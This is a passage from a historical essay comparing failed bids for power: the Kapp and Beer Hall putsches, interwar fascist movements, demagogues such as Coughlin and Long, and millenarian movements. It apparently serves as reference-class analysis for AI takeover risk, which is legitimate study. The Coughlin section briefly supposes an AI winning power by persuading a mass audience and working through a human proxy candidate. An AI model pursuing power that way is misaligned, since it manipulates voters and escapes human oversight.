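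Historians have argued about whether Kahr ever meant to join the putsch. Ziegler points to documents published in 2023 which suggest that he opposed it from the start and played along until he was free to act. Hitler told the court that Kahr should have said openly that he meant something different by a march on Berlin. The complaint may be fair, given how Kahr's circle had talked that autumn, but it also shows how much Hitler had relied on soldiers under other people's command.

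### What each putsch lacked

Kapp held the capital and the government buildings, and no army unit tried to drive him out. But he could not govern, because the people who ran the railways, the bank and the ministries would not work for him. Threatening to shoot them did not help, since he had too few soldiers to force 12 million people to work.

Hitler had the opposite problem. In April 1924, five months after the putsch, an alliance of Nazi and other nationalist groups won 17% of the vote in Bavaria and about a third in Munich. So he had a large and fairly devoted local following, but it could not get past roughly 130 policemen who obeyed orders. Even if he had taken Munich, he would still have faced the rest of Germany, where his party was illegal.

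Popular consent does not always beat force. The strike of 1920 worked against a weak government that much of the army merely tolerated. A few weeks later, the army was willing to fight the armed workers in the Ruhr, and it defeated them.

### The trial

The national government wanted to try the Munich plotters before a special court in Leipzig, but Bavaria insisted on trying them at home. Its leaders presumably preferred a friendly court, since some of them had discussed a coup of their own. The trial lasted from 26 February to 1 April 1924.

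The presiding judge, Georg Neithardt, let Hitler speak for about three and a half hours on the first day and seldom interrupted him afterwards. When Hitler got too loud, Koch writes, the judge told him to speak "a little more quietly", since everyone could hear him very well. The prosecutor praised Hitler as a highly gifted man who had earned a respected position through hard work. Newspapers around the country reported all this, and Hitler, who had been a local agitator, became a national figure.

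The court found that the defendants had acted from purely patriotic motives. It acquitted Ludendorff and gave Hitler five years, the minimum for high treason, with the prospect of parole after six months. The law also required judges to deport foreigners convicted of this crime, and Hitler was still an Austrian citizen. In his closing speech, he asked the court only that it not deport him. The judges agreed, on the grounds that the rule could not apply to someone who thought and felt as German as he did. A prominent criminal lawyer wrote at the time that this was arbitrariness rather than justice.

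Hitler was also on probation for an attack on a political opponent, and the same judge had presided over that case. *'The Trial of Adolf Hitler' details the 'what if' moments*, a book review in The Christian Science Monitor, notes that neither the judge nor the prosecutor brought it up. Some writers have argued that the court therefore had no legal right to offer Hitler early release. Koch thinks they are confusing two kinds of probation, but still considers the offer a serious mistake because Hitler showed no remorse and was likely to offend again.

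### Elections and the SA

Hitler left prison on 20 December 1924. He promised Bavaria's new premier, Heinrich Held, that he would act only within the constitution, and refounded the party on 27 February 1925 in the same beer hall. Less than two weeks later, Bavaria banned him from speaking in public and kept the ban in place for two years. At the end of 1925 the party had about 27,000 members, half as many as before the putsch.

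Before 1923 the Nazis had boycotted elections and relied on alliances with other paramilitary groups. The US Holocaust Memorial Museum's *Adolf Hitler* describes how they then ran for office, courted voters whom other parties neglected, and put their own paramilitaries strictly under party control. The SA continued to attack opponents and intimidate voters, so the new strategy was legal only in the sense that Hitler meant to take office through elections and an appointment instead of by storming the ministries.

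Seats in parliament were also useful because members received allowances and immunity from prosecution. Joseph Goebbels, who ran the party in Berlin, was open about this before the election of May 1928. Schneider quotes him announcing, "We come as enemies!" and promising to collect weapons from democracy's own arsenal.

The Nazis then won 2.6% of the vote and twelve seats. They had spent three years on the new strategy, with a leader the whole country had heard of, and a forecaster would have had good reason to write them off. The Depression changed their prospects: they won 18.3% in September 1930 and 37.3% in July 1932, which made them the largest party. They never won a majority in a free election, but President Paul von Hindenburg appointed Hitler chancellor on 30 January 1933. (Anyone counting bids for power has to decide whether 1923 and 1933 are one case or two.)

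The legal route weakened both defences that had stopped Kapp. Brecht observed that officials in 1920 could refuse to serve a usurper out of loyalty to the president, whereas in 1933 the president had appointed the new chancellor. Schneider thought a general strike was no longer realistic either, because unemployment was catastrophic and the labour movement was bitterly divided.

### Leniency or learning

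Hitler's biographer Ian Kershaw said in an interview reported in Dawn's *New German film to shed light on Hitler's trial* that the light sentence made an enormous difference. If Hitler had received a long sentence, Kershaw said, the radical right would have stayed divided and a Hitler dictatorship would probably not have happened. Koch thinks a long or life sentence would most likely have prevented both the Second World War and the Holocaust.

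There is some evidence for Kershaw's view. While Hitler was in prison, members of the organisation that replaced the banned party were soon quarrelling. Ludendorff, the obvious alternative leader, won only 1.1% of the vote in the presidential election of March 1925, three months after Hitler's release. But Hitler's sentence would have had to be much longer than five years, because even if he had served all of it, less his time in custody before the verdict, he would have come out around the end of 1928, well before the party's breakthrough. Deportation might also have failed, because Austria did not want him back and, according to Hoser, blocked a later plan to expel him.

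Other historians put more weight on what the Nazis learned. Schneider argues that the republic's enemies concluded from 1920, and again from 1923, that they should wear democracy down from within instead of attacking it openly. Ziegler likewise attributes Hitler's change of tactics to his experience of the putsch. The lesson mattered, since conservatives could hardly have accepted the party while it was still planning to take power by force. But Hitler also had little choice, because he was on parole and needed the Bavarian government's permission to have a party at all.

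Leniency and learning explain less in Hoser's account. He writes that the Nazis had rebuilt an effective organisation by the late 1920s but had no political weight until the economic crisis brought them voters. On this view, leniency and learning kept the party in existence and ready, but it might have remained a fringe party permanently if the economy had held up.

The Kapp conspirators were also treated leniently. Parliament voted an amnesty for most of them in August 1920, and the courts convicted only one, who, like Hitler, received the minimum sentence of five years. Lüttwitz came home under another amnesty in 1925 but never came near power again, since he had no movement to return to. The court's leniency helped Hitler far more because he did have a movement to return to.

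The court's leniency probably still mattered more than what Hitler learned from the failure. Many failed leaders could have worked out that a putsch was a bad idea, but only those who were alive and free could act on it. A Bavarian court had sentenced Eugen Leviné, the communist who led Munich's second council republic, to death in 1919. Hitler's second chance was therefore unusual, and he owed it largely to judges who agreed with much of what he said.

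## Interwar fascist movements that did not take power

Hitler was the second fascist leader to head a government, after Benito Mussolini, who became prime minister of Italy in October 1922. Their success encouraged imitators in nearly every European country, nearly all of whom failed to take power. The imitators wore coloured shirts, drilled private militias and promised national rebirth under a strong leader. They are a better comparison for Hitler than the communists of 1919 because they used similar methods in the same years.

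### How many tried

Payne (1995), in *A History of Fascism, 1914–1945*, counts a movement as fascist if it broadly matches a three-part description. It wants to revive the nation through a new authoritarian state. It opposes liberals, communists and old-fashioned conservatives, though it may make deals with the conservatives. It has a recognisable style, with mass rallies, a party militia, a cult of youth and of the leader, and a belief that violence is good in itself. Authoritarians who relied mainly on religion or monarchy usually fall outside the definition. Other historians define fascism differently, and according to an essay in The New York Review of Books, it is all but impossible to find a core that all the national movements shared.

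Payne describes more than thirty fascist or near-fascist organisations in twelve countries of western, northern and central Europe (not counting seven tiny British groups mentioned only in a footnote). None of these organisations took control of a state by its own efforts. Most were very small. If the definition of fascism were applied strictly, France would have had only one fascist party, the Francistes, which hardly anyone joined.

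Payne estimates that fascists won the support of roughly a fifth of voters or more only in Italy, Germany, Austria, Hungary and Romania. Mann (2004) names the same five countries as fascist strongholds and adds Spain, where the main fascist party won 0.7% of the vote in 1936 and grew only as the country fell into civil war. Italy is an awkward fit for Payne's threshold, since the Fascists won just 35 of 535 seats in May 1921 (Paxton, *The Anatomy of Fascism*, 2004).

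Mussolini and Hitler were the only fascist leaders who gained control of a state by their own efforts. So the success rate was two in five among movements that had already won mass support, but perhaps one in twenty or less among all that tried. Nobody could tell at the start which movements would win mass support.

| Movement | Peak | Furthest stage | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| British Union of Fascists | About 50,000 members, 1934 | Surviving as an organisation | Government banned it in 1940 |
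| Lapua Movement, Finland | Tolerance or help from mainstream parties, 1929–31 | Winning followers; its successor party held seats and joined a wartime coalition | Government banned it after a failed revolt in 1932 |
| Rex, Belgium | 11.5% of the vote, 1936 | Gaining seats (21 of 202) | Lost 17 of its seats in 1939 |
| Iron Guard, Romania | 272,000 members and officially about 15.5% of the vote, 1937 | Sharing in government, 1940–41 | Army crushed it in January 1941 |
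| Arrow Cross, Hungary | About 750,000 of 2 million votes, 1939 | Running what was left of the state, after Germany installed it in 1944 | Soviet army overran the country |

### Britain and Belgium

Sir Oswald Mosley started with far more advantages than Hitler. Paxton rates him as probably the cleverest and best connected of the fascist leaders. As a junior minister in the Labour government, he proposed in 1930 to fight the Depression with public works and borrowing. Labour's leaders rejected the plan, so he resigned and founded his own party, which won no seats in 1931. After visiting Mussolini, he founded the British Union of Fascists (BUF) in October 1932. It had a detailed economic programme, the support of the *Daily Mail* and, soon, about 50,000 members.

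In June 1934 Oswald Mosley's British Union of Fascists (BUF) held a large meeting at Olympia, an exhibition hall in London, where its guards turned spotlights on hecklers and beat them up. At the end of that month Hitler had 150 to 200 people murdered, including leaders of his own SA. Nine in ten BUF members then left, by Paxton's account, and so did Lord Rothermere, who owned the *Daily Mail*. Mosley turned to antisemitism and sent his men to swagger through London's East End, where many Jews lived. After opponents fought to stop a march there in October 1936, Parliament banned political uniforms and gave the police more power over demonstrations. A campaign against war brought the membership back to 20,000 or 25,000 by 1939, but the BUF never won a seat in Parliament. The government banned it in 1940 and imprisoned Mosley.

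Léon Degrelle, a young Catholic publisher, did much better in Belgium at first. His party, Rex, won 21 seats in May 1936 after campaigning with a broom as its symbol and promising to sweep out the corrupt old parties. Payne does not consider Rex fully fascist at this point, but Paxton calls it, at least briefly, the most successful fascist vote-winner in western Europe.

The following April Degrelle forced a by-election in Brussels and stood against the prime minister, Paul van Zeeland. Parties from the communists to the Catholics supported van Zeeland, and Church leaders disowned Rex. Degrelle won about 20%. This was a larger share than Rex's national vote a year earlier, so he may not have lost many supporters, although the party had always done better among French-speakers. But he had made the by-election a vote on himself, and about four in five voters rejected him. Two years later Rex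 lost most of its seats. Paxton's explanation is that protest voters can leave as quickly as they came unless the party has shown that it can represent some important interest.

### Finland

Finland's right-wing Whites had beaten the Reds in a civil war in 1918, and many of them still feared communism a decade later. The Lapua Movement took its name from a small town where an anti-communist riot broke out in 1929. It attracted prosperous farmers and devout small-town Lutherans, and wanted to destroy Finnish communism and then set up a more authoritarian government. Its members kidnapped opponents and drove some of them to the Soviet border. For about two years the more moderate right-wing parties cooperated with the movement or tolerated it. Parliament passed the anti-communist laws it demanded, and in 1931 the movement helped a sympathetic conservative, Pehr Evind Svinhufvud, become president.

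On 27 February 1932 about 400 armed men broke up a Social Democratic meeting at Mäntsälä, north of Helsinki. Lapua's leaders joined them, called on supporters across the country to come armed, and demanded that the government resign. Many of the rebels belonged to the Civil Guard, a volunteer force of some 100,000 men who had mostly been on the White side, but the great majority of the Guard stayed at home and the army remained loyal. Svinhufvud told the rebels over the radio to go home and promised that only their leaders would be punished. They gave up within days, almost without bloodshed. The government then banned the movement under one of the laws parliament had passed against the communists.

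Lapua's supporters founded a party in its place, the People's Patriotic Movement. It won 8.3% of the vote in 1936 and joined a national unity government in 1941, during the war with the Soviet Union. Payne considers it too religious and conservative to be truly fascist. He also thinks the revolt strengthened Finnish democracy, because the other middle-class parties and the Socialists rallied to defend it.

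### Romania's Iron Guard

The Legion of the Archangel Michael, better known as the Iron Guard, got much further. Its leader, Corneliu Codreanu, recruited students first and then peasants, touring remote villages on horseback with religious and patriotic banners. By the end of 1937 the Legion had enrolled about 1.5% of Romanians, compared with 1.3% of Germans in the Nazi Party when Hitler became chancellor and less than 1% of Italians in the Fascist party a few months before Mussolini took office. In the December 1937 election the Legion officially won about 15.5% of the vote. Payne describes the election as corrupt and partly manipulated, and reports that a Romanian police chief later put the Legion's true share slightly above 25%.

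By membership, then, Codreanu was at least as good as Hitler at winning followers, but it did not help him much. No party had a majority, and King Carol II first tried a minority government led by a rival antisemitic party that had won 9% of the vote. On 10 February 1938 Carol made himself dictator. Codreanu accepted this and told his followers to lie low, but the police arrested him in April, and a military court sentenced him to ten years of forced labour. On 30 November his guards took him and thirteen other Legionaries out of prison and strangled them, and officials claimed that the prisoners had tried to escape.

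Horia Sima, who was running the Legion by then, had started a bombing campaign that Codreanu tried to stop from prison. Sima planned a rising for January 1939, but in Payne's account he cancelled it because too few soldiers sympathised. (Paxton writes that the rising went ahead and the dictatorship put it down.)

The Legion finally entered government by invitation. In 1940 Romania had to cede large territories to its neighbours, and Carol abdicated in September. The new dictator, General Ion Antonescu, wanted the Legion's popular following, so he made it the only legal party and Sima his deputy. Legionaries set up their own police and seized Jewish property, and the economy fell into disorder. In January 1941 Antonescu obtained Hitler's approval and began to reduce Sima's powers. The Legion revolted on 21 January and carried out a pogrom in Bucharest that killed more than a hundred Jews.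 The army crushed the revolt within days. Hitler had backed Antonescu over the most popular fascists in Romania, presumably because he needed a stable country and its soldiers more than he needed the Legion. Antonescu later provided thirty divisions for the Russian front.

### Hungary's Arrow Cross

Ferenc Szálasi's Arrow Cross won an even larger share of the vote, and Payne ranks it second in popularity only to the Nazis among Europe's fascist movements. Szálasi was neither charismatic nor a good organiser. Payne compares him with Mosley and attributes the difference in their success to their countries rather than their abilities. Many discontented Hungarians had few other parties through which to protest. But Admiral Miklós Horthy had ruled Hungary since 1920 and neither needed nor wanted to share power.

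In October 1944, with Soviet troops in Hungary and Horthy trying to leave the war, the Germans removed Horthy and installed Szálasi. Arrow Cross militiamen murdered thousands of Jews in Budapest before the Soviet army overran the rest of the country. Szálasi's followers had not put him in office, and he had been far more popular in 1939, when he had no power.

Fascists could not count on German help either. When Germany invaded Norway in April 1940, Vidkun Quisling, whose party had never won much more than 2% of the vote, declared himself in power. Hitler agreed to set him aside after six days. Paxton explains that Hitler usually found a conquered country's existing conservative elites more useful than its fascists.

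### Milder crises

One explanation for these failures is that most countries were not in enough trouble. Britain and France had won the war, and both had long experience of parliamentary government. Britain's economy began to recover after 1931 under a coalition that most people accepted. According to Payne, fully fascist parties in the stable democracies of northern and central Europe did not win more than about 2% in general elections. The one brief exception was the main Dutch fascist party, which won nearly 8% in 1935 and declined as conditions improved.

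Unemployment alone does not explain well why some fascist movements grew strong. The Depression put about a quarter of Germany's workers out of a job, but Payne points out that unemployment was nearly as high in the United States, and equally high in some other countries where fascism remained weak. Mussolini took office seven years before the Depression began. National humiliation is not much better as a single explanation, because Romania also had a strong fascist movement, even though the country had doubled in size after the First World War. Payne therefore expects strong fascist movements only where several conditions coincided, including a new and unsteady democracy, a divided party system and an earlier nationalist movement.

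Even this combination mainly predicts who would win a large following. It doesn't explain why Codreanu and Szálasi, who had one, were shut out.

### Laws and coalitions

Some democracies also defended themselves deliberately. Giovanni Capoccia's *Defending Democracy* (2005) compares the laws against extremists and the governing coalitions of Czechoslovakia, Belgium and Finland. In Belgium and Finland the coalitions probably mattered more than the laws. Degrelle was free to run in Brussels and lost because his opponents agreed on one candidate. Finland banned Lapua only after its revolt had collapsed and its conservative allies had deserted it.

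Banned movements often continued under new names. Czechoslovakia dissolved the Nazi party of its German minority in 1933, and two years later the new Sudeten German Party won 60% of the German vote. France dissolved its paramilitary leagues in June 1936. The largest, Colonel François de La Rocque's Croix de Feu, became an ordinary political party and claimed 800,000 members by 1938. The French ban may still have done some good, since La Rocque gave up paramilitary rallies and moved towards the centre.

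Germany also had defensive laws. Chancellor Heinrich Brüning banned the SA's uniformed activities in April 1932. His successor, Franz von Papen, lifted the ban in June, and political violence killed 103 people over the next several weeks. A coalition against Hitler was also much harder to form than one against Degrelle. From July 1932 the Nazis and the Communists together held more than half the seats in parliament, and the Communists treated the Social Democrats as enemies no better than the Nazis. Unlike the Belgians, Italy's prime minister, Giovanni Giolitti, allied with the Fascists, putting them on his electoral list in 1921.

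The comparison gives reasonable support to the view that defensive coalitions helped keep fascist movements out of power. These coalitions needed a majority of parties willing to defend democracy, and they were easiest to form while the movement was small. Laws did little once a government no longer wanted to enforce them.

### Rulers who kept fascists out

In much of eastern and southern Europe, dictators stopped the fascists, though Carol and Horthy did so only for a time. António Salazar suppressed Portugal's fascists, and Francisco Franco kept Spain's as a subordinate part of his regime. Austria's chancellor, Engelbert Dollfuss, set up a Catholic dictatorship and kept the local Nazis out of power. They murdered him in an attempted coup in July 1934, but his successor put them down. Payne argues that fascist movements needed democracy, even though they despised it, because they could not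 grow without the freedom to organise and campaign.

This explanation does not apply to Britain, Belgium or Finland, which remained democracies. For the other countries, it is supported by a comparison with Italy, where the Fascists could organise freely until Mussolini took office. The comparison with Germany is more complicated, because President Hindenburg's chancellors had governed by emergency decree for nearly three years before Hitler's appointment and could have continued. They already had most of the powers that Carol used against Codreanu, but they were unwilling to rule indefinitely without popular support, which the Nazis could offer.

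### Conservative allies

Paxton gives the most general explanation, which is that fascists reached power only where conservatives let them into government. No fascist movement took over an established state by force, and neither Mussolini nor Hitler won a majority in a free election. As the Fascists marched on Rome in October 1922, King Victor Emmanuel III refused to sign an order for martial law and asked Mussolini to form a government, much as Hindenburg later asked Hitler. In Britain the Conservatives had a comfortable majority from 1931 and no reason to talk to Mosley.

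An objection is that this comes close to restating the outcome, since an invitation to govern was the last step to power. One also has to explain why conservatives invited fascists in some countries and not in others. *Five Stages of Fascism*, Paxton's 1998 essay, compares farm strikes in Italy and France. When farm workers in Italy's Po Valley went on strike in 1920 and 1921, the state did little, and landowners turned to Fascist squads to break the strikes. France had similar strikes in the summers of 1936 and 1937, and a far-right farmers' movement, the Greenshirts, offered volunteers to bring in the harvest. But the French government, though led by a Socialist, sent in the police, so landowners had little need for the Greenshirts. Conservatives called on fascists when they feared the left and no longer trusted the state to deal with it.

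An invitation into government was not enough to secure power. In Romania, General Antonescu brought the Legion into his government and destroyed it four months later. The terms of entry seem to have mattered. The Legion's leader, Sima, agreed to serve as deputy to Antonescu, who controlled the army. Hitler refused to be vice-chancellor in 1932 and held out for the chancellorship, although the delay nearly ruined his party. Its vote fell from 37% in July to 33% in November, its treasury was almost empty, and one of its most senior leaders was negotiating with the government behind Hitler's back.

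Papen, who resented that General Kurt von Schleicher had just replaced him as chancellor, rescued Hitler by secretly arranging a government with Hitler at its head and himself as deputy. Papen expected to be the one in charge. Paxton writes that by this stage the decision lay with about half a dozen men around the president. Hitler's millions of voters had made him worth bargaining with. Codreanu and Szálasi had large followings too, but the few people who could have given them the same chance did not want to.

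## Demagogues whose followings never became state power

Demagogues build followings by playing on popular grievances. Like some fascist parties, they have often attracted huge numbers of people but never governed. They have done this without a militia or much of an ideology. Examples include General Georges Boulanger and Pierre Poujade in France, and Father Charles Coughlin and Huey Long in the United States.

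Their followings are hard to compare because the available figures measure different things, and movements tend to publish their largest number. Listening to a weekly broadcast takes much less commitment than voting for the speaker, and voting takes less than years of work in a local branch.

| Leader | Measured following | Claimed or doubtful figures | Furthest stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boulanger | 245,236 votes in Paris, January 1889 | None | Gaining seats (he had been war minister before he had a movement) |
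| Poujade | 2.48 million votes (11.7%), January 1956 | Up to 800,000 members | Gaining seats (just over 50) |
| Coughlin | About 30 million listeners; 892,000 votes for his candidate | 5 million members | Surviving as an organisation |
| Long | 7% in a secret national poll, 1935 | 4.6 to 7.5 million club members | Gaining territory (he ran Louisiana) |

### Boulanger

France lost a war and territory to Germany in 1871. Many people hoped that Boulanger, a handsome general who paraded around Paris on a black horse, would avenge the defeat. The Radicals, a group of left-wing republicans, insisted that he become minister of war in January 1886. More moderate republicans, who feared he would start another war, formed a government without him in May 1887 and sent him to a command in Clermont-Ferrand. A crowd at the railway station tried to stop him from leaving.

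The government dismissed Boulanger from the army in the spring of 1888 for his political activities, which made him eligible for parliament. He then ran in one by-election after another on a vague promise to revise the constitution. After winning a seat he would resign it and run somewhere else, and in August 1888 he won in three departments at once. He used each contest as a vote on himself, as Degrelle tried to do in Brussels half a century later.

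Irvine's encyclopedia article *Boulanger Affair* attributes much of this success to a secret bargain. Boulanger promised royalist leaders that he would help restore the monarchy, and they promised to support his return to government. Royalists paid for his campaigns, and their local agents worked with his. Outside Paris he never faced a conservative opponent, and most of his votes came from people who normally voted for royalists or Bonapartists. A smaller number came from republicans who would never knowingly have voted for a king. So Boulanger had plenty of votes, but he depended on the royalists' organisation, and most of his own followers did not want the monarchy restored.

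On 27 January 1889, Boulanger won in Paris by 245,236 votes to 162,875 for the main republican candidate. The Spectator reported that ministers had expected to win by 40,000, and that nearly 150,000 of his votes had come from republicans. Police counted more than 30,000 supporters in the streets that night. Some of his closest allies, including Paul Déroulède, leader of the nationalist League of Patriots, urged him to seize power at once, but he refused.

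It is uncertain whether Boulanger could have seized power. The minister of war, Charles de Freycinet, later wrote that nobody could say Boulanger would have failed if he had marched on the president's palace. Garrigues (2009), in *Le Général Boulanger et le fantasme du coup d'État*, counts two earlier chances, in December 1887 and April 1888. On the second occasion, according to the police official Louis Lépine, Boulanger only had to wave his hat and the crowd would have stormed parliament. But both accounts come from memoirs, and officials who have survived a scare have some reason to exaggerate it. Déroulède tried and failed to draw a general into a coup in February 1899, so a coup was probably harder than Boulanger's disappointed supporters thought.

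The supporters who had urged Boulanger to seize power mostly blamed his refusal on a lack of nerve. The nationalist writer Léon Daudet claimed that he had only wanted to enjoy the cheering and go to bed with his mistress. Garrigues thinks the refusal was consistent with Boulanger's beliefs, since he had publicly condemned Louis-Napoleon's coup of 1851 and was preparing for the general election in September. A brochure by the Sénat, the upper house of the French parliament, mentions timidity but gives more weight to his respect for the law. His secret promise to the royalists casts doubt on his republicanism, but they too meant to win through elections, and in January 1889 he had little reason to gamble on a coup.

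Within two days of the Paris vote, the premier proposed restoring single-member constituencies and making plebiscite-style campaigns a crime, according to the Press Association's *The French Elections*. Under the existing system, a by-election covered a whole department, which suited a national celebrity. Single-member constituencies and a ban on running in several places at once were law by the general election. Bonnet's (1999) report for the Senate traces France's long tradition of forbidding multiple candidacies to Boulanger's use of them. This supports the opponent of *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do*, who argued that societies notice strange new tactics and push back.

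In March ministers also leaked that they were about to arrest him. Irvine thinks this was almost certainly a bluff, but Boulanger panicked and fled to Brussels on 1 April. In August the Senate, sitting as a court, convicted him in his absence of plotting against the state. The case against him was weak, but his absence looked like an admission of guilt. In the September elections, royalists and Boulangists together won no more seats than conservatives had won in 1885. Boulanger won a seat in Paris, but the Chamber annulled his election and gave the seat to his opponent. He killed himself in 1891.

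Boulanger's flight probably did less damage than it seems. Irvine writes that the royalists knew him too well to be surprised, and kept carefully planning for a joint majority. But local officials worked hard for the republicans, and many Boulangist candidates were rogues whom few voters wanted. Boulanger could win almost any seat he ran for, but his appeal didn't transfer to several hundred other candidates.

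### Poujade

Poujade kept a stationery shop in Saint-Céré, a small town in south-western France, and in 1953 he began organising shopkeepers to obstruct tax inspections. That November he founded the Union for the Defence of Tradesmen and Artisans, which published its own newspaper. The highest estimate of its membership is 800,000, though that may be the movement's own figure.

On 2 January 1956, Pierre Poujade's candidates won 2.48 million votes and just over 50 seats in the National Assembly. Their share of the vote was slightly larger than that of the Christian Democrats or of the Radicals and their allies, both of which had helped to govern France since the war. But those parties won over 70 seats each and could form coalitions with the Socialists without Poujade's support. He had not run himself. His deputies were mostly small businessmen who agreed about taxes but had no real programme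 for government, and the Assembly soon annulled the election of several of them.

In May 1958 settlers and army officers in Algiers revolted, and France's Fourth Republic collapsed. Parliament turned to Charles de Gaulle, the country's wartime leader, who had a national reputation and many admirers in the army, although such crises are supposed to give outsiders their chance. In the November election, held without proportional representation, his new party won 189 of 466 seats and Poujade's movement lost nearly all of its seats.

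Paxton attributes the decline of Rex in Belgium to its representing no important interest. This only partly explains the equally fast decline of Poujade's movement, which did represent shopkeepers. There were too few shopkeepers to govern France, and Poujade had little to offer anyone else, so even with voters, members and seats, he had no way into office.

### Coughlin

Coughlin, a Catholic priest in Royal Oak, near Detroit, had by far the largest audience of the four. He began broadcasting in 1926, mainly to children, and turned to economics and politics during the Depression (Tull, 1965, *Father Coughlin and the New Deal*). In January 1931 the CBS network asked him to leave out anything objectionable. He spent his next broadcast attacking the request, and by one estimate listeners sent 1.25 million protests. CBS dropped him that April, so he bought time from individual stations and built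 his own network. In a 1938 Gallup poll, 27.5% of Americans said they had listened regularly before the 1936 election, which implies about 30 million people.

Charles Coughlin supported President Franklin Roosevelt at first, but turned against him when Roosevelt did not adopt his ideas about money and banking. In November 1934 Coughlin founded the National Union for Social Justice. He claimed it had five million members, but the United States Holocaust Memorial Museum's *Charles E. Coughlin* puts the number of paying members at more than one million by the 1936 election.

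In June 1936 Coughlin launched the Union Party with Francis Townsend, who campaigned for old-age pensions, and Gerald L. K. Smith, who had worked for Huey Long. Its presidential candidate was William Lemke, a congressman from North Dakota. Coughlin calculated that 8% of the vote would deny Roosevelt a majority and leave the choice of president to the House of Representatives. Lemke won 892,000 votes, less than 2%, and carried no states. By Coughlin's own estimate, only one in ten of his members had voted for Lemke.

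Tull gives many reasons, above all Roosevelt's popularity. The party also had only four months to organise, and it failed to get on the ballot in New York, California and Louisiana. In New York, Lemke's supporters would have had to write in the names of 47 electors within three minutes. But these obstacles explain only the last part of the drop from listeners to voters. In a poll in June 1936, before the campaign had begun, 7% of Americans said they would be inclined to support Coughlin's choice for president. So about three-quarters of his audience were not inclined to follow him even before ballot access or organisation could matter. Many people evidently liked listening to him but still preferred Roosevelt.

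Coughlin's broadcasts did change votes. Wang (2021), in *Media, Pulpit, and Populist Persuasion*, compared otherwise similar counties where hills and other obstacles weakened his signal by different amounts. Where the signal was one standard deviation stronger, Roosevelt's share of the vote in 1936 was about 2.4 percentage points lower. In an interview for the American Economic Association's *Demagoguery on the airwaves* (2021), Wang says Coughlin persuaded about 28% of his listeners to vote against Roosevelt. The equivalent figure for Fox News in an earlier study was 11%.

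However, most of the votes Roosevelt lost in this way went to the Republicans, and only a few went to smaller parties like Coughlin's. The losses were also far too small to decide the election. If a quarter of voters listened to Coughlin, and 28% of the listeners who would otherwise have chosen Roosevelt turned against him, Roosevelt lost perhaps five percentage points, and he still won by 24.

Of the four, Coughlin is the closest parallel to an AI that works through a human proxy. As a Catholic priest, he had no realistic chance of becoming president, so he had to transfer his listeners' loyalty to somebody else. He chose William Lemke, whom Tull describes as a notoriously ineffective speaker. An AI could presumably choose a better candidate, but even a good one would have had to persuade people who already liked Roosevelt.

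Coughlin also depended on other people to reach his audience. He became openly antisemitic in 1938, and the following year the broadcasters' association adopted rules that led nearly all stations to refuse him airtime. In 1942 the government barred his newspaper from the mail, and the Church ordered him to give up politics.

### Long

Huey Long, unlike Coughlin, already controlled a government. He was governor of Louisiana from 1928 to 1932 and kept control of the state after he moved to the US Senate. Louisiana got paved roads and free schoolbooks, and a contemporary account on History Matters calls him the "sole dispenser of boons and headaches". Loyal legislators decided which debtors could postpone their payments. He once used the National Guard to try to steal a mayoral election in New Orleans, according to The Conversation's *How the first horse race poll changed American political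 history* (2015).

In 1934 Long launched Share Our Wealth, a plan to tax the rich heavily and guarantee every family a home and an income. He promoted it through speeches, a free newspaper and local clubs, and Smith toured the South to set up the clubs. There were reportedly 27,000 clubs by 1935. The Saturday Evening Post's *Long before Trump* (2016) puts their membership at 4.6 million, while *Presidential Candidate*, a page on a website about Long, puts it at more than 7.5 million. Both figures probably come from the movement's own claims.

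Long did not expect to become president in 1936. The Conversation describes a plan to run as an independent and take enough votes from Roosevelt to elect a Republican, who would make the Depression worse and leave Democrats with no choice but Long in 1940. His plan is uncertain, since American Heritage (1986) also lists a challenge for the Democratic nomination and support for a Republican as possibilities.

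Roosevelt's campaign manager took the threat from Long seriously enough to arrange a secret poll in April 1935. The pollster, Emil Hurja, posted 150,000 ballot cards in the name of a fictitious magazine, and 31,000 came back. He put Roosevelt at 49%, an unnamed Republican at 43% and Long at 7%. He estimated that Long's candidacy would give the Republicans 122 electoral votes and leave Roosevelt a modest majority. The poll was badly flawed, partly because Hurja ignored replies from people on government relief, who strongly favoured Roosevelt. But that June Roosevelt unexpectedly called for steep taxes on the rich, and the historian Arthur Schlesinger later wrote that he meant to "steal Long's thunder".

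On 8 September 1935 Carl Weiss shot Long in the Louisiana Capitol, and Long died two days later. Weiss was the son-in-law of a judge whom Long was trying to remove. Long's national following broke up. Smith took what he could of it to the Union Party, which won 4,386 votes in the entire South, and Roosevelt won 89% of the vote in Louisiana.

Long's plan for 1936 would almost certainly have failed. Roosevelt won nearly 61% of the vote, so he could have lost seven points to Long and still had a majority. No one can be as confident that Long would have failed in 1940. He was only 42 when he died, he had already taken over one state, and he might have found a better opportunity. But he might also have done no better outside the South than Coughlin did. His supporters' behaviour after his death is weak evidence either way, because they could no longer vote for him.

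### Counting bids that ended early

When a patient moves away before a medical study ends, researchers record how long they followed the patient and leave the outcome open. Statisticians call this censoring. A list of bids for power should treat Huey Long similarly. It should record that he gained control of Louisiana, that he had no share in national government, and that the outcome of his national bid is unknown.

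How to count Long depends on the question. An estimate of how often attempts to control a country succeed should count him as a failure, because being murdered is one of the risks of trying. Leaving out everyone who died in the attempt would make success look too common. But if the question is whether voters and rival parties would have stopped him, he should count as missing data.

The usual methods for censored cases assume that the reason a case ended early is unrelated to its chance of success. This is doubtful for assassinations, because people seldom kill a politician who has little chance of gaining power. One can instead calculate the success rate twice, counting every unresolved case first as a failure and then as a success. The two results may differ widely if there are only a handful of cases, but a few unresolved cases in a list of hundreds would make little difference.

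The category should also be narrow, or admirers of any defeated leader will argue that he belongs in it. Codreanu's bid counts as a failure because the government that killed him wanted to stop him, and taking power required surviving such a government. Boulanger's also counts as a failure because his candidates lost the 1889 election.

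## Millenarian movements that won belief and then collapsed

A millenarian movement expects the world to be transformed suddenly and totally, often on a stated date. The word comes from Christ's thousand-year reign in the Book of Revelation, but CenSAMM's *Millenarianism, Millennialism, Chiliasm, and Millenarism* (2021) describes similar hopes in Judaism, Islam, Hinduism and Buddhism, and among groups awaiting rescue by extraterrestrials. People who expect the world to end in October have little reason to bring in the harvest, so such movements can ask their followers for far more than a vote or an hour of listening to the radio.

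| Movement | Believers | What tested the belief | Political aim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anabaptists of Münster, 1534–35 | Most of a city of about 8,000, and many in the Netherlands | Easter 1534, then a siege | To rule the city and, later, the world |
| Sabbatai Zevi, 1665–66 | Much of the Jewish world | His conversion to Islam | A restored Jewish kingdom, by miracle |
| Millerites, 1843–44 | About 50,000 | 22 October 1844 | None |
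| Xhosa cattle-killing, 1856–57 | Most Xhosa | Several missed dates, the last in February 1857 | Relief from colonial rule, by the return of the dead |

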